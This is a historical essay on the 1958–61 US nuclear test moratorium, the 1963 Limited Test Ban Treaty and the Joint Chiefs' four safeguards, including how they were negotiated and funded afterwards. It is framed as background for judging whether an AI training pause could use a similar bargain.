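# Safeguards and laboratory funding in nuclear test bans, and whether an AI pause could use the same bargain

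## Nuclear testing, the weapons laboratories and the moratorium of 1958 to 1961

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states to stop some or all experimental explosions of nuclear weapons. The United States has negotiated several since 1958, and the people best placed to obstruct them were often those whose work they would stop: military commanders who wanted better weapons and the scientists who designed them. Presidents who wanted a ban offered these people something in return, such as permitted tests, secure laboratory budgets, or test sites kept ready in case the other side cheated. From 1963 such promises went by the name of safeguards, meaning measures a government takes on its own to offset a treaty's military risks. (International inspections of nuclear material share the name and are a different thing.)

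An AI pause, an agreed or legally imposed halt or limit on training more capable AI models, would also stop the work of well-funded researchers whose advice governments rely on. Whether the nuclear bargain could work for AI depends partly on what American officials feared from a test ban. They formed those fears largely from 1958 to 1961, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing.

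### Tests and smaller experiments

Designers explode a device to find out whether a new design works. Military planners want to know what a weapon's blast, X-rays and radio disturbance would do to missiles, ships, radars and satellites. Testing can also show whether warheads already in service remain reliable. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, an official of the US arms control agency gave Congress much the same list in 1983 when he explained why testing had to continue.

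A test's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 yielded fifteen megatons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) equates this with a thousand Hiroshima bombs. Radioactive fallout from the test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and alarm about fallout did much to make testing a political issue around the world.

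Bravo was an atmospheric test, like nearly all tests up to then. The alternative was to bury the device. In September 1957 American scientists fired a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier about 800 feet inside a mesa in Nevada, and found no radioactivity above ground. The physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe described the result in a technical report that Lay sent to the president's National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958). They thought designers could make most of their measurements underground at little extra cost. They also saw that burial might be the best way to cheat on a ban, because a buried explosion can be detected only by the ground shaking it causes. The report estimated that even with some seventy monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union and China, about 300 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from small tests. For the next five years, negotiators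 argued about inspecting such tremors.

Whether a ban should cover experiments that release almost no nuclear energy has been disputed repeatedly. In a one-point safety test, scientists set off a warhead's conventional explosive at a single point, as a fire or a crash might, and hope for almost no nuclear yield. The yield is sometimes higher. One such test in December 1957 yielded 500 tons and dropped detectable fallout on Los Angeles. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists limit the nuclear material so that a chain reaction barely starts and adds no more energy than a few pounds of explosive. In a subcritical experiment, they shock plutonium with explosives in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

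In 1958 nobody had settled which experiments a test moratorium would prohibit. Edward Teller, director of the Livermore laboratory, wanted the government to permit explosions up to at least 100 tons because no one could detect them. Norris Bradbury, director of Los Alamos, answered that a safety test with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of a moratorium and would make only a trivial difference to what the country gained or lost from one. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history by a senior Los Alamos test scientist that four colleagues completed after his death, describes the exchange. Los Alamos eventually ran a small, secret series of hydronuclear experiments during the moratorium.

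### The laboratories and the government

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs. The government set up Livermore, in California, in 1952 as a second design laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. Sandia began as an offshoot of Los Alamos and engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. In the 1950s all three depended on funding from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme. They had no other customer for warheads, so a test ban could remove the reason for much of their budget.

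Officials depended on the laboratories in turn, because hardly anyone else understood warhead design well enough to say what the United States would lose under a ban. Of the eleven people on the panel that wrote the 1958 report for the National Security Council, four came from Los Alamos or Livermore. When President Kennedy wanted advice in 1961 on whether to resume testing, his panel included Bradbury and Livermore's John Foster. These advisers were experts, but they had a stake in the advice they gave. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, whom Ogle quotes, noticed that Livermore scientists had earlier stressed how easily the Soviets could test in secret caverns, but now insisted that underground testing was inadequate for the United States.

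The weapons laboratories were divided over a test ban. Livermore resisted one and looked for ways around it, while much of the Los Alamos staff thought a ban might be good for the country. Bradbury told the AEC in January 1958 that Los Alamos had become bogged down in producing designs to order, and that a moratorium might at least give its scientists time to think. Teller sent the AEC a thick list of work and concluded that it was far more than Livermore could do.

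### Why a treaty needed their consent

Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it, so 34 of the hundred senators can block one. Few senators can judge claims about warhead physics themselves, so at the hearings they listen to the laboratory directors and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. Their opposition can therefore defeat a treaty that most senators would otherwise support. Burr and Montford judge that hostile testimony from the Chiefs would have doomed a test-ban treaty in 1963.

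A moratorium needs no such vote, so Eisenhower was able to announce one over the Pentagon's objections. The Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors had the most influence when a president wanted a permanent ban.

### The halt

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets did the same, while the two countries and Britain negotiated a treaty.

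Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC until that summer, and senior Pentagon officials held that the country needed tests to keep its lead in weapons technology. According to the National Academies, the president's own science advisers told him that a ban would serve American security, given the state of the two countries' weapons programmes. Willard Libby of the AEC estimated that the laboratories' scientists could spend eighteen months to two years usefully analysing data from recent tests. Bradbury warned that after a couple of years the purpose of Los Alamos would no longer be obvious. Bernard O'Keefe, of the instrument contractor EG&G, expected the AEC to make contractors dismiss anyone they could replace within sixty days.

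Eisenhower tried to reassure the laboratories in advance. On the day of his announcement, he wrote to all three directors that their staffs should continue weapons research with undiminished vigour, and that he had told the AEC to plan how to keep the laboratories vital. When Libby proposed capping the laboratories at 3,000 people each, his fellow commissioners let the idea drop because of the letter. But Eisenhower also wanted a smaller federal budget, and the AEC cut about $10 million from operating funds for weapons for the 1960 fiscal year.

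Before the deadline the laboratories tested as much as they could. In Nevada they had planned 11 tests for the autumn but carried out 37 in seven weeks. One last device was still hanging from its balloon when the deadline passed at midnight on 30 October. Ogle recalled that "the testing system was tired, tired, tired" and that the mood was one of relief.

During the moratorium, the laboratories mostly did replacement research, which is work funded to keep researchers occupied when they can no longer do their former work. Los Alamos analysed old test data, moved test engineers to Rover, a nuclear rocket project, and designed instruments to detect other countries' explosions. Livermore worked on a nuclear ramjet engine, methods for detecting buried tests, and Plowshare, a plan to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. Plowshare devices were similar enough to weapons that planning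 for them kept bomb designers in practice, which was part of the project's appeal. Even so, Los Alamos nearly lost its ability to measure how a chain reaction builds up inside a device, and morale collapsed in the group that studied the inner workings of thermonuclear weapons.

The military's testing organization collapsed during the moratorium. The Army had 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the Pacific proving ground, at the end of 1958 and about 20 a year later. The Air Force's special weapons centre shrank from roughly 1,000 people to 14. Planners had decided that the United States would never again test in the atmosphere, so they saw little reason to pay to keep the ability to do so. In late 1959 the secretary of defense ordered all test preparations to stop. Eisenhower let the moratorium expire that December and declared the country free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.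 No country except France tested.

By 1961 diplomacy had also become an obstacle to readiness. AEC officials charged tunnelling in Nevada to an earthquake-detection programme, because visible preparations might suggest that the United States was negotiating in bad faith. That July newspapers reported on the tunnels after a press tour. Livermore asked for more construction, arguing that the secret was already out, but the AEC refused because it had orders to do nothing else that reporters could pick up.

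### The Soviet resumption

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within two days. Foster, in his foreword to Ogle's history, counts 45 Soviet tests in 65 days, while the National Academies count 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. American estimates of the largest test's yield ranged from 57 to 63 megatons, somewhat above the now usual figure of about 50. By either count, the series was so large that the Soviets must have prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating.

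The United States resumed testing underground in mid-September, about two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The scientists were available, but equipment was short. A mid-August review had found that Nevada could support perhaps four shots with useful measurements, and the AEC had not yet bought all the cable for the rest. The White House wanted an explosion by a fixed date. The AEC told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than the data, and Bradbury's senior staff at Los Alamos called the procedure insane.

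Atmospheric testing took much longer to resume. The Pacific series began in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets had started, with a new military task force and a borrowed base at Christmas Island. Several of its rocket-launched tests failed, and one rocket burned on its pad and contaminated it with plutonium. It is hard to say how much of this trouble the idle years caused. Ogle's colleagues did blame those years for the general strain of the Pacific operation, because no program like Rover or Plowshare had kept its people and equipment together.

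### Kennedy's standby argument

On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced in a broadcast address that he would resume atmospheric tests in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty. He ruled out another uninspected moratorium and also rejected stopping tests again while staying ready to resume them. He said a free society could not keep its best scientists concentrating on an experiment that had no set date and might never take place, or keep large technical laboratories fully alert on standby until another country broke an agreement. His administration had studied the option, he said, and found it impossible, not just difficult.

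The argument runs together three worries that call for different remedies.

One concern is that good scientists may leave, or stop caring, if their work has no outcome. Money and interesting problems are the natural remedy, and on the whole they seem to have worked. Ogle found that most of the experienced testing staff had stayed for the full 34 months. But Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told a House panel in 1985 that the weapons programme had lost many people. Ogle may have meant the test crews, and Thorn the whole weapons programme. Thorn was also arguing against a new ban at the time.

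Losing knowledge is a separate problem from losing staff, because a laboratory that keeps everyone still cannot learn what only an explosion would reveal. In May 1959 military officials and laboratory directors listed the moratorium's penalties in these terms: less certainty about warheads, weapon types they could not develop, and no data on high-altitude explosions. More troubling, according to Thorn, the laboratories had certified some weapons during the halt on the basis of calculations alone, and later tests showed that some did not work as expected. However, most of the weapons exploded at Christmas Island in 1962 performed very well, and Kennedy's own panel had found no urgent technical need to resume testing in August 1961. The risk was real, but nobody could tell how large it was without testing, which made it hard to bargain over. Reducing it required more than paying salaries; it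 took permitted tests or, decades later, the programme of experiments and computing known as stockpile stewardship.

Being ready to test required islands, aircraft, drilled holes and cable. The record supports Kennedy's concern about being caught unprepared, though it fits the armed forces better than the laboratories he spoke of. The laboratories had never really been on standby, since they had rockets, canals and detectors to work on. The organisations that did nothing but wait declined. People disagreed about how much a delay in resuming tests mattered. Bradbury thought an immediate testing response unimportant. "What do a few months matter?" he asked, pointing out that a new weapon took four years to get from test to stockpile.

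## The four safeguards attached to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the three governments had never settled their dispute over inspections. The treaty therefore restricted the weapons laboratories far less than the moratorium had. They could keep testing new designs, though at greater expense and without certain kinds of experiment, so Kennedy had much less reason to fear that they would sit idle on standby. He still had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who made their support conditional on four safeguards.

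### How the Joint Chiefs came to support the treaty

In April 1963 the Chiefs opposed any ban. Burr and Montford quote them arguing that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep American nuclear technology ahead. In June they advised that a complete ban would be incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect or provided adequate on-site inspection.

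The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a limited ban in a speech on 2 July. Two weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the proposal in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), sent to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. They set six criteria. Neither the ban nor any secret Soviet testing could weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union. The United States must also keep testing underground, stay ready to test in the atmosphere, be willing to leave the treaty on reasonable evidence of cheating, and be able to leave without complicated procedures.

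The Chiefs doubted that the proposed ban would preserve America's relative strength, even if the Soviets complied. The United States could no longer test very large weapons, from 10 to 100 megatons, or hold training exercises with real tactical nuclear weapons. It could not fully measure how nuclear explosions would affect its missile silos, or how well missile defences would work. The Chiefs also thought the Soviets could get away with an occasional test of up to 20 kilotons high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere. They concluded that the ban would be "militarily disadvantageous", by an amount they found hard to assess, and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put it in the national interest. But they thought it less risky than a complete ban, and noted that enough underground testing could keep the laboratories active and help them retain key scientists.

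On 27 July, after the treaty text was settled, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the secretary of state political questions that the Chiefs wanted answered, according to a State Department list of documents on the negotiations. The Chiefs had said that only nonmilitary reasons could justify the treaty, and they were now asking about those reasons.

On 12 August they endorsed it. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they explained that they had deliberately set aside their former positions and begun with four criteria:

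1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important area of nuclear weapons that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
2. Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously harm the balance of military power.
3. The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay, on reasonable evidence of a violation or if its national interests were in danger.
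4. If the treaty did not completely meet the first two criteria, it must bring adequate compensating advantages elsewhere.

Underground testing and readiness to test in the atmosphere were no longer on the list. The Chiefs now described them as things the United States should do alongside the treaty, and further down the page they made both safeguards. The clause about compensating advantages was new as a formal criterion. It made a treaty much easier to support, because one could now fall short on military grounds and still meet the Chiefs' criteria.

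The Chiefs' own findings supported the need for that clause. They judged the Soviet Union ahead in high-yield weapons, in knowledge of those weapons' effects, and in the explosive power it could get from a given weight, which matters because missiles can carry only limited weight. The two countries were about even at intermediate yields, and the Soviets lagged somewhat at low ones. Under the treaty, the United States could not overtake the Soviets on the largest weapons, but the Soviets could probably close the low-yield gap in time by testing underground. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), reported more optimistic testimony from McNamara, who thought the United States was clearly superior below a few megatons and expected the ban to prolong its lead.

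The Chiefs gave several reasons for accepting the treaty anyway. They had never thought it important to build weapons as large as the ones the treaty put out of reach. They judged that the United States was clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war, counting missiles, bombers and stockpiles as well as technology. And they thought that whatever the Soviets learned from secret tests would be a relatively minor factor "if adequate safeguards are maintained". In July the Chiefs had thought that cheating could give the Soviets progress the United States could not match. Soviet weapons can hardly have changed much in four weeks, but by August the United States had signed the treaty, and the Chiefs had consulted the State Department, the CIA, and the AEC and its laboratories, among others.

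The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the most weight to politics in their argument. They wrote that a further split between the Soviet Union and China would be "a major political achievement" with important military benefits. A treaty that most of the world joined should also slow the spread of nuclear weapons and ease tension. In the Chiefs' view, these possibilities offset the technological disadvantages they foresaw. The safeguards had the more limited purpose of reducing the risks that the treaty still carried. The Chiefs made them a condition, so Kennedy may well have needed the test programmes and laboratory buildings to win their support. But the political benefits also mattered. In July the Chiefs had asked for overriding nonmilitary reasons, and by August they believed they had found some.

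Their most serious reservation, also not a technical one, was the fear that "a euphoria in the West" would make the United States and its allies less vigilant and less willing to pay for defence. This helps explain why they asked for programmes, since a government that publicly promises to expand testing and maintain its laboratories commits itself to keep spending.

### What each safeguard was for

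The Chiefs lettered their safeguards (a) to (d) and described each in a sentence. On 14 August a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, under John Stennis of Mississippi, asked for details. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, replied on 23 August with a set of standards for each safeguard. His letter and one from Taylor appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a hearing that October. Taylor wrote that the actions Gilpatric described met the Chiefs' requirements as they then foresaw them. Gilpatric's standards repeat the Chiefs' own almost word for word, so the Chiefs had set the condition and also written the test for whether the government met it.

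**Safeguard A** provided for underground testing. The Chiefs wanted "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests because they feared that American weapons would stop improving while the Soviets caught up. Under Gilpatric's standards, the programme would pursue as many of the aims of unrestricted testing as feasible. It would run as fast as the existing laboratories could manage, and the government would expand them if that proved too slow. The kind and size of tests would be limited only as far as the spirit of the treaty required. The laboratories were assured of their most important work, and the armed services gained better warheads. People who hoped that a partial ban would gradually wind down testing had reason to be disappointed.

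**Safeguard B (1963)** promised modern laboratory facilities and research programmes that would attract and keep scientists. It was meant to prevent the loss of talent that Kennedy had warned of in 1962. Gilpatric offered adequate budgets, up-to-date buildings and helpful personnel policies, and mentioned sabbatical leave. The promise covered the three weapons laboratories and seven military laboratories that studied the effects of nuclear explosions. He thought the laboratories' existing research, which ranged from reactors to nuclear rockets, would be "more than sufficient" to hold first-rate people, so the safeguard was partly a promise to continue existing work.

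It is unclear how much the scientists needed reassuring. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that laboratory staffs had grown even during the moratorium (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963, an extract from the Congressional Record). But officials did mean the safeguard to raise morale as well as provide equipment. At the October hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer asked why the AEC was suddenly backing a health and safety building that Los Alamos had wanted since the 1950s and that the president's budget office had struck out. General A. W. Betts, who directed the AEC's work for the military, replied that the country had decided to upgrade the laboratories to show their staff that weapons work still mattered. Hosmer suggested that the purpose was at least partly psychological, to give top scientists "eyeball evidence that something is going on", and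 Betts agreed that it partly was. Hosmer then asked whether scientists would get excited about this building. Bradbury said he would put nothing else above the three projects Los Alamos had before the committee, and that safety mattered to everyone who worked there.

**Safeguard C (1963): readiness to test in the atmosphere.** The Chiefs worried that the Soviets would abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a large series of atmospheric tests, much as they had ended the moratorium in 1961. Gilpatric set targets for the time between a decision to test and the first explosion: about two months for a weapon already in the stockpile, about three for a new design, and about six for a test of a weapon's effects. The last return to atmospheric testing had taken nearly eight months. McNamara said that the six-month target, the hardest to maintain, would be met in about a year.

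The military testing organisation, which had fallen apart during the moratorium, benefited most. It would have a permanent nucleus for a task force, specially equipped aircraft, and a base at Johnston Island in the Pacific, where crews were already dredging the harbour. Kennedy had said in March 1962 that this sort of standby was impossible. A letter to him dated 24 September 1963, printed in the Congressional Record as *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* (1963), quoted that warning. The 1963 plan partly avoided the problem, because the scientists would be busy with underground tests and only the base, the aircraft and the task force would have to be kept on standby.

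Some technical witnesses saw no need to hurry. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so the 90 days' notice the treaty required before withdrawal would do little harm. Bradbury had made much the same point about the delay in 1961.

**Safeguard D (1963): detection.** The Chiefs asked for better means of catching violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department's detection network stood to gain, as did the treaty's supporters, because better monitoring made cheating riskier for the Soviets. Gilpatric argued that the Soviets could never be sure how large a test they could hide. Estimates of that size differed. Harold Brown, by then the Pentagon's head of research, testified that a cheat who wanted to be reasonably sure of escaping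 notice could not go above one kiloton in the atmosphere or at high altitude, a twentieth of the Chiefs' July figure for tests over the southern hemisphere. Gilpatric's standard for this safeguard was the loosest of the four, committing the government to improve detection as far as was "both feasible and remunerative".

The Chiefs got less from Kennedy than their list might suggest, because he had already made similar promises. As Gilpatric reminded the senators, Kennedy had said in a broadcast on 26 July that the country would remain ready to resume all forms of testing. On 8 August, four days before the Chiefs' statement, Kennedy told the Senate that the laboratories would keep up active development, including underground tests. The Chiefs added detail and tied their support to the promises, which made it embarrassing for Kennedy or his successors to neglect them.

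### The Senate hearings, Kennedy's letter and the vote

The Foreign Relations Committee held the main hearings, joined by senators from two other committees. The FAS, which sent the physicist Freeman Dyson and the defence analyst Donald Brennan to testify for the treaty, reported that almost no one questioned the need for the safeguards. The committee recommended approval by 16 votes to 1, but Stennis's subcommittee found "serious—perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages. The FAS observed that the subcommittee's report quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal. One of the generals was Curtis LeMay, who sat on the Joint Chiefs as head of the Air Force, so some doubt remained among the Chiefs despite their joint statement.

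On 9 September, the day the full Senate began its debate, Democratic leader Mike Mansfield and Republican leader Everett Dirksen went to see Kennedy. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported that he agreed to write to senators about his nuclear plans. The resulting *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), dated 10 September, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances".

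Four of Kennedy's eight assurances covered the Chiefs' safeguards in different words. He promised that underground testing would continue "vigorously and diligently", with the money, people and equipment it needed. He also promised to stay ready to test in the prohibited environments, to improve detection, and to maintain strong weapons laboratories. The other four assurances addressed worries that the Chiefs' list had left out. The treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, the United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, and signing alongside East Germany did not mean recognising it. Research on peaceful nuclear explosions, a Livermore speciality, would continue. Kennedy also hoped that other nations would change their policies enough to make a more comprehensive treaty possible, and said that underground testing would continue until they did.

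Dirksen read the letter to the Senate on 11 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) judges that the assurances were instrumental in securing Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's. That may be right, but the letter reads more like something Dirksen could show to other people than a condition of his own vote. He and Mansfield had suggested it. Kennedy thanked them, said he was only restating what his officials had already told the committees, and agreed that the letter would help to dispel senators' fears.

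At least one senator used it this way. Vance Hartke of Indiana cited the president's assurances about underground tests and readiness when he announced that he would vote for the treaty. He also had his own reasons, chiefly that ending fallout might save infants from death and crippling. Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, whose views on military matters carried weight, also supported the treaty, though the FAS called their support significant but far from enthusiastic. Stennis and Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, opposed it, apparently too late to change many votes.

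The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 of those 99 votes, so fifteen supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. That many might have switched if the Joint Chiefs had opposed the treaty. It is harder to say whether they would have if the Chiefs had supported it without asking for anything in return.

Kennedy's letter had no legal force. The Senate can attach conditions to the resolution by which it consents to a treaty, but in 1963 it voted down proposed reservations, and the assurances stayed outside the resolution. In a 1999 speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service, then-Senator Joseph Biden said that a president's statement of policy cannot bind later presidents, while conditions in a resolution of ratification do. Kennedy also could not guarantee the money, which only Congress can provide, though he wrote that he was confident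 Congress would support his policies. He died ten weeks after signing the letter, and Lyndon Johnson inherited the promise.

The letter did have political force, because many of the senators who had relied on it would also vote on the budgets. At the October hearing, Hosmer called the proceedings an implementation of part of the president's promises, and said he did not know whether anyone had overall responsibility for keeping them. In 1976 President Ford decided on his own to reduce the promise of prompt readiness to a "basic capability."

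### Where the laboratory leaders stood

Los Alamos director Bradbury testified for the treaty, while Livermore director Foster, former Livermore director Teller and former AEC chairman Lewis Strauss testified against it. These positions could have been predicted from the arguments over the moratorium, before the Chiefs wrote anything about safeguards. Bradbury had seen some good in a halt as early as 1958, so he didn't need persuading. Foster was the obvious person to persuade with the safeguards. Kennedy told reporters on 20 August that he had already met both directors about keeping the laboratories "activated and vital", but the FAS still counted Foster among the main opposing witnesses.

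The safeguards could hardly have satisfied Teller, because he objected to giving up atmospheric tests at all. He told the committee there was a good chance that the Soviets had gained a "decisive lead" from their tests of 1961 and 1962, and that they now wanted to stop the United States from learning the same things. He thought the country needed atmospheric tests to perfect a defence against missiles. In his worst case, the Soviets would build such a defence, abandon the treaty in a day, and spend the next week on 100 or 500 explosions to see whether it worked. They would have lost a treaty if it failed, but if it worked, "they will have won the world". He said the United States would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months.

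Gilpatric's target was three months for testing a new design and six months for testing weapons effects. The government could therefore keep its readiness promise in full and still test too late to satisfy Teller. More money for Livermore would not have solved this problem either.

Other scientists thought he was wrong about what a missile defence needed. Brown said the main difficulties were spotting warheads early, telling them from decoys and handling many at once, and that nuclear tests had little to do with any of these. Herbert York, Brown's predecessor at the Pentagon, expected missiles to keep a large advantage over defences and thought the country should concentrate on making sure its own missiles got through. Brown and York had both directed Livermore before taking jobs in Washington, so the laboratory's former directors disagreed with one another.

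Opponents also wanted tests of very large weapons and of how well missile silos would survive an attack. McNamara replied that the United States had repeatedly decided against very large weapons in the 1950s, when it could have developed them. He said it could allow for uncertainty about silos by designing them conservatively, building many missiles and spreading them out. None of these disputes depended on how well the government funded its laboratories.

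Supporters sometimes made Teller sound more isolated than he was. Fulbright told the Senate that every witness but one thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks, adding that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller". His count cannot be right if Foster and Strauss also opposed the treaty.

The 1963 bargain was between the president, the Chiefs and the doubtful senators. The laboratories benefited from it without having to agree to anything. Their share did not depend on their directors' testimony, and the October bill proposed more than twice as much new construction for Livermore as for Los Alamos. The promises may have softened the laboratories' resistance, but the public positions of Foster and Teller show no sign of it.

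### Would the ban slow the arms race?

After weeks of talk about aggressive testing and maximum readiness, some people wondered what the ban was for. According to the FAS, several witnesses said it might speed up the arms race. They had grounds for saying so, because Gilpatric had told the Senate that underground testing would expand beyond the existing plan for the year, and his standards called for underground tests to serve as many of the banned tests' purposes as possible. Even the *New York Times* felt it had to explain in an editorial that the treaty was not meant to give the arms race another spurt.

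Most of the technical witnesses replied that it need not do so, partly because the ban would prevent some developments, such as tests of very high-yield weapons. Kennedy had not promised much more. He said in his message of 8 August, excerpted in Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*, that the treaty would inhibit the nuclear arms race but not prohibit it. Hartke said that it would not end the race but might lead to later limits. McNamara instead valued the ban because it would slow Soviet progress and so preserve American superiority. That may have reassured senators, but it was not a reason to expect either side to stop competing.

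Forty years later, Burr and Montford called the treaty a significant success for public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers. They also concluded that it made new weapons easier for both to develop, since underground tests became routine.

The FAS wanted the major powers to move on quickly to banning underground tests as well, but the safeguards made that harder. To get the limited treaty approved, Kennedy had promised senators a vigorous programme of underground tests. A complete ban would have to stop those tests, and he would need the same senators' votes to approve it. By the end of September, the FAS noted, the press was widely reporting that the senators' reluctance had dampened his plans for further arms control.

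## How the 1963 safeguards were carried out, 1963 to 1993

Congress passes budgets a year at a time, so Kennedy and his successors had to find money for the safeguards every year. The first request reached the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect. The AEC wanted to spend an extra $109.8 million that year on underground tests and on readiness to test in the atmosphere, plus $17.9 million on twelve construction projects. It paid for the tests and readiness without a new appropriation, using money left over from the previous year and savings from buying less uranium and cutting other weapons work.

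Hosmer thought this was a small part of what Kennedy had promised. He estimated that all four safeguards would cost about $1 billion for buildings and equipment, plus $250 million a year to keep everything ready. The Defense Department was paying for some of the work separately, so his figures and the AEC's are not directly comparable.

### Underground testing

Safeguard A (1963) committed the United States to a vigorous underground test programme, and the country tested more often after the treaty than it had in the 1950s. The table uses the standard count, which leaves out British devices exploded in Nevada.

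| Years | US tests per year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 6 to 77 | 24 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | – |
| 1962 | 96 | – |
| 1963 | 47 | – |
| 1964–70 | 38 to 56 | 45 |
| 1971–79 | 15 to 27 | 21 |
| 1980–89 | 11 to 18 | 16 |
| 1990–92 | 6 to 8 | 7 |

About two thirds of the United States' 1,030 nuclear tests came after the treaty. The public did not know the full number at the time. A 1977 hearing record from the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, includes an entry on unannounced American and Soviet tests since 1963.

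In 1963 nobody could be sure how much weapon designers would learn from underground tests. The military urgently needed to know, because the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow with nuclear-armed interceptors. X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space travel a long way, so American warheads had to survive an interceptor exploding nearby. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which handled nuclear weapons matters for the Pentagon, used underground explosions to test how well weapons withstood such effects.

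In a 1971 statement that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Carl Walske, the secretary of defense's assistant for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963 the United States would not have known fairly reliably how vulnerable its missiles were. He added that the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets, and that an effective American missile defence would most likely have been unattainable.

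Walske helped to oversee the programme, which gave him a reason to praise it. But the missiles did exist, and Minuteman III, which carried several independently aimed warheads, began to enter service in 1970. If Walske was right about missile defence, Teller had been too pessimistic when he told senators that it required atmospheric tests.

The military also found new reasons to test. In the mid-1960s the Defense Atomic Support Agency wanted proof that every new strategic missile could survive nearby nuclear explosions, while officials worried about the budget thought this unnecessary. The agency's director, General Harold Donnelly, turned to his friend and classmate General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who arranged for the Chiefs to require it, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947-1997* (2002).

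Testing slowed after 1970, but new treaties did not stop it. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. By September the AEC was asking Congress for money to conduct some tests earlier than planned, much as the laboratories had hurried to finish tests before the 1958 moratorium. When Senator Claiborne Pell opened hearings on the threshold treaty in 1977, he said the world was still waiting for the complete ban that the parties to the 1963 treaty had promised to pursue.

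The Joint Chiefs of Staff were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. According to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), they complained in March 1977 that the White House had no definite procedure for reviewing and approving tests. They said that without one, the United States could not carry out the aggressive and comprehensive programme the safeguards called for. The United States conducted 20 tests that year.

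### The laboratories' buildings and staff

Safeguard B (1963) promised modern laboratories that would keep good scientists. Of the $17.9 million for construction, the AEC proposed $8.8 million for Livermore, $4.8 million for Sandia, $3.7 million for Los Alamos and the rest for the Nevada test site. Much of the money was for overdue improvements to ordinary working conditions. Livermore's chemists would move from trailers into a $5.9 million building, its engineers would leave their Second World War barracks, and the cafeteria would get an extension and 225 chairs.

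These were modest sums for laboratories whose existing buildings and equipment had cost $466 million, and they went towards better conditions for existing staff. The AEC assured Congress that the projects continued existing programmes and would not affect total government employment. It justified a $3.8 million building at Sandia by saying that engineers and technical assistants made up a growing share of a workforce whose total size was constant.

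By 1976 even keeping those people had become difficult. That April, Congress passed a bill giving an extra $57 million to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's weapons work. A memorandum for President Ford, *Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) Authorization* (1976), said the money would help ERDA keep about as many scientists on nuclear weapons as the year before and would restore testing to "a minimum required level". That level was far from the pace Gilpatric had promised in 1963.

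### Detecting other countries' tests

The money for Safeguard D (1963) went largely into work that had started before the treaty. The best-known programme was Vela, whose first two satellites went into orbit a week after the treaty took effect. They carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion in space would give off. Later satellites also had light sensors that could detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The United States launched twelve Vela satellites, the last two in 1970.

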